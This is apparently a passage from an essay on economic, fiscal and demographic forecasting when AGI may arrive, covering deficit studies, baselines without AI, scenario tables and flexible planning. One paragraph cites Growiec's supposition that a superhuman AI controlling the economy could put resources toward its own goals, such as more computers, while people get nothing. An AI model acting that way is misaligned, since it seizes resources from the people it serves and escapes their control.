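Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, estimate that a larger, once-in-a-generation productivity boom could cut the yearly deficit from about 6 to 2 percent of GDP within ten years. But people might live longer and so draw more in pensions, displaced workers might need support, and interest rates might rise. The government might also spend more on defence in an AI arms race, and collect less tax as income moved from workers to owners of capital. Together these effects could offset more than half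 of the reduction, leaving a deficit of at least 4 percent of GDP.

The Budget Lab at Yale reached similar conclusions. In its most optimistic scenario, with strong productivity growth and no mass unemployment, the debt levels off as a share of the economy, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). In one of the lab's scenarios, AI lowers the deficit by 1.6 percent of GDP, but by only 0.8 percent after allowing for job losses and help for displaced workers, according to Gaudette and Moller's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?* (2026).

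These studies cover booms much smaller than the one AGI might bring. A decade of 15 percent growth would leave output 3.3 times as large as a decade of 2 percent growth. The same debt of 175 percent of GDP would then be about 53 percent of GDP, before accounting for any change in interest rates, taxes or spending. So AGI could plausibly fix the public finances, while a more ordinary AI boom probably couldn't. A government that counts on AI to pay its debts needs the larger boom to arrive before the debt causes a crisis.

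### A baseline for measuring AI's effect

A projection without AI can be useful as a counterfactual even if everyone expects it to fail as a forecast. To say how much AI has changed output or emissions, an economist has to estimate what they would have been without it, and the arrival of AGI would not in itself make that estimate wrong. Ye and colleagues, for example, needed a model run without AI before they could attribute 0.1 or 0.8°C of extra warming to it.

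The baseline still has to be accurate about the world without AI, and its ordinary errors limit what anyone can learn from the comparison. If projected growth over ten years is typically off by half a percentage point a year, projected output at the end of the decade will typically be off by about 5 percent. Nobody could use that baseline to detect an AI effect of 1.6 percent, the size of Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, but a 32 percent effect would be obvious.

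Most official baselines also don't exclude AI entirely. The Congressional Budget Office includes a small boost from AI over the next decade, so Dynan and colleagues measure only AI's effect beyond that boost. The office has not published its assumptions about AI in later decades, so outsiders can't fully separate AI's contribution to the debt projection for 2056.

Growth might also have slowed without AI, in which case comparing actual growth with an official baseline would understate AI's effect. If growth would have fallen to 1 percent a year and AI keeps it at 2 percent, a comparison with a baseline of 2 percent will show no effect, even though AI is responsible for half of the growth. Economists could reduce this problem by publishing several baselines without AI, including one in which older sources of growth run out.

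### The world into which AGI would arrive

If AGI is some years away, projections are a good guide to the age structures, debts and infrastructure that countries would have when it arrived. If it came in 2040, Japan would still have many pensioners and few young workers, and coastal cities would have the sea defences they had built by then.

Public debt would affect how governments could respond to AGI. A straight line between the budget office's figures for 2026 and 2056 puts American debt at about 136 percent of GDP in 2040. If AI then put millions of people out of work, the government might want to pay everyone a basic income. Dynan and colleagues calculate that $15,000 a person would cost more than $5 trillion a year, nearly as much as all federal spending today apart from defence and interest. A government already deep in debt would find it harder to start such payments before the extra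 growth from AI raised tax revenue.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues argue in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) that governments can wait for signs of job losses before they expand unemployment insurance or retraining, but that raising the money and building the administrative capacity takes years. An ordinary debt projection shows whether governments are likely to have the money.

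Projections are most reliable for the next 10 to 20 years. The National Research Council found that uncertainty in population forecasts compounds very little over the first 25 years or so. Combining the probability of AGI with its effect on each quantity shows how much AGI would reduce that reliability. For example, a 95 percent interval for the number of adults in 2040 might still contain the true number in 90 percent of futures with AGI, while a similar interval for output might always miss in those futures.

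| Chance that AGI takes effect by 2040 | Coverage for the number of adults | Coverage for output |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 94 percent | 76 percent |
| 65 percent | 92 percent | 33 percent |

If AGI takes effect as soon as it exists, the lower probability is close to the Forecasting Research Institute panel's view and the higher one is close to Alexander's dates. A housing ministry could use the same adult population figures on either view, but a finance ministry would have much more reason to care which view was right.

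### The case for spending the effort elsewhere

All of these uses take time, which Alexander doesn't want to spend on an unlikely future. His objection is stronger for governments and research funders. Someone who spends a year refining a baseline for 2100 can't spend that year preparing for AGI, which might matter more and receive less attention.

Some evidence points to neglect. *Existential Risk from Transformative AI* (Growiec, 2024) cites estimates that only about 400 people worldwide were working on making AI safe and aligned with human goals in 2022. About $50 million went to reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, while companies spent billions making AI more capable. Those figures are old, but Douglas Elmendorf, one of Dynan's co-authors and a former head of the Congressional Budget Office, told The Center Square in July 2026 that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with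 AI's effect on taxes and spending.

Preparation may also be worth more now than later, because AI could speed up events so much that officials have little time to study a problem once it appears. Forethought imagines the technological and political changes of the past century happening in a decade. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days.

How much this counts against projections depends on who would do the other work. A demographer who stops modelling fertility won't necessarily be good at AI safety, while a young economist choosing a subject could work on either. Extending a projection also takes little work, since a demographer who has run the calculation to 2050 needs only fifty more rounds on a computer to reach 2100. Improving the assumptions takes much more work, and for someone who is 90 percent sure of AGI by 2060, better assumptions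 about births in the 2080s have little practical value.

Sarma and colleagues add that preparing for early AGI has opportunity costs too. Badly designed rules could burden small companies or hold up useful research, and nobody can count the inventions this would prevent. They recommend measures that would help whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050, such as hiring government staff who can test AI systems. This advice is sensible for inexpensive measures, but it doesn't settle how to divide a limited budget between AI and, say, flood defences, because no single measure covers both.

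### Putting AGI into the forecast

One way to reduce the conflict is to have the same forecasters study both branches. Growiec describes the OECD's projections of world output to 2060 and the UN's population projections to 2100 as conservative extrapolations that implicitly assume AI will have no significant effect. He thinks this is defensible for a central path, given how uncertain the technology is, but that the ranges around it should "really explode" in later years, as human extinction and very fast growth both become more likely.

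Growiec therefore suggests also tracking paths in which transformative AI arrives in 2030, 2040, 2050 or 2060. The table shows how world output could grow on these paths if AI brings ten years of 15 percent annual growth and output otherwise grows by 2 percent a year. Output in 2026 is set to 1.

| AI's effects begin after | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 | 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 7.9 |
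| 2040 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 7.9 |
| 2050 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 6.5 | 7.9 |
| 2060 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 7.9 |
| Never | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Someone planning a power station for 2040 needs to know only whether the boom will start in the next few years, because output in 2040 is the same on all the other paths. If the plan is for 2070, they need to know whether the boom will start by 2060, but not in which year.

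Growiec also warns that output and people's consumption might stop moving together. A superhuman AI that controlled the economy could put resources into its own goals, such as more computers, while people got nothing. Forecasters would then have to project output and human consumption separately, because output figures alone could show a boom even if everyone was poor.

At least one official body has tried something similar. In June 2025, the Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, compared the historical trend in living standards with a future in which machines eventually produce everything. Thornhill's *Who's right about AI* describes the bank's central forecast, in which AI raises growth in output per person to 2.1 percent a year for ten years, and another scenario in which humanity dies out and GDP falls to zero.

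Dynan and colleagues use scenarios to describe what would happen to public finances if AI had certain effects. They don't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Fewer people in work | Who gets the extra income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | none | everyone, in proportion to income |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | none | the richest fifth |
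| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 2 percent | the richest fifth |
| Capital wins | 1 point | 6 percent | capital owners in the richest fifth |

The scenarios help a government see which policies would be useful in several futures and which in only one. Help for displaced workers, for example, matters in the last two scenarios. But a government can't calculate an expected saving without probabilities, which Dynan and colleagues consider exceedingly difficult to assign. It would have to get them from another source, such as a panel of forecasters, or choose measures cheap enough to be worthwhile across a wide range of probabilities.

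Sarma and colleagues want forecasts to be conditional on decisions as well. A minister considering a new law could compare two probabilities of an event, one with the law and one without, to estimate whether the law would make the event more or less likely. She couldn't learn that from a single forecast of 20 percent.

Forecasters could also end their projections earlier. Korinek and colleagues end their AI scenarios in 2030, and some demographers think population forecasts shouldn't go beyond about 30 years. A short horizon avoids false precision, but it doesn't help a city whose wall will stand for 70 years. The National Research Council prefers to publish the long forecast with an honest range and let users decide where it becomes too wide to be useful. Forecasts that leave out AGI would need much wider ranges for users to make that decision well.

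### Plans that can change

When nobody can narrow the range, a planner can choose measures that are easy to change. The National Research Council gives the example of a school planner who rents extra space because she doesn't know how many pupils will come. Suppose a new building costs $20 million and lasts 40 years, while renting costs $0.9 million a year. There is an even chance that the town will need the space for 10 years or for 40. Ignoring interest, the average costs are:

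| Plan | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Build now | $20 million |
| Rent for as long as necessary | $22.5 million |
| Rent for 10 years, then build if pupils still need the space | $19 million |

Renting costs more than building if the planner never revisits the decision. It becomes the best choice only because she can revisit it after ten years, when she will know more about births and AI.

Dynan and colleagues suggest that governments start a small programme to help displaced workers, or buy a modest amount of company shares for a public fund, and expand either if AI causes serious disruption. Waiting until the effects are clear would allow better-targeted policies, but could take too long. They note that much of the debate over American jobs lost to Chinese imports came after the damage had become entrenched. If a small group of owners received most of the gains from AI, they might also become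 powerful enough to block changes later.

Parliament could write the expansion into law in advance. One proposal would start help for workers automatically if unemployment stayed above a set level, and another would have the public fund start buying shares once capital's share of income passed a threshold. Several European countries already link the retirement age to life expectancy, so a medical breakthrough that lengthened lives would raise the retirement age there without a new political fight.

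Sarma and colleagues are more cautious about automatic triggers based on what AI can do. AI systems have already passed professional exams and reached other milestones that once seemed remarkable, but no single one has dramatically changed policy. People also dispute what a milestone means once a system reaches it. Sarma and colleagues recommend using milestones as reasons to review a plan. For example, if AI could complete several-week software projects on its own, planners who had assumed AGI would arrive late would have to reconsider.

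Unemployment is a better automatic trigger than a test score, because statistical offices measure it every month and people who lose their jobs need help whatever the cause. An ordinary recession could set it off, but that mistake would do little harm. The larger danger is that AI displaces workers faster than the agency can process their claims, so the government would have to hire and train staff before unemployment rose.
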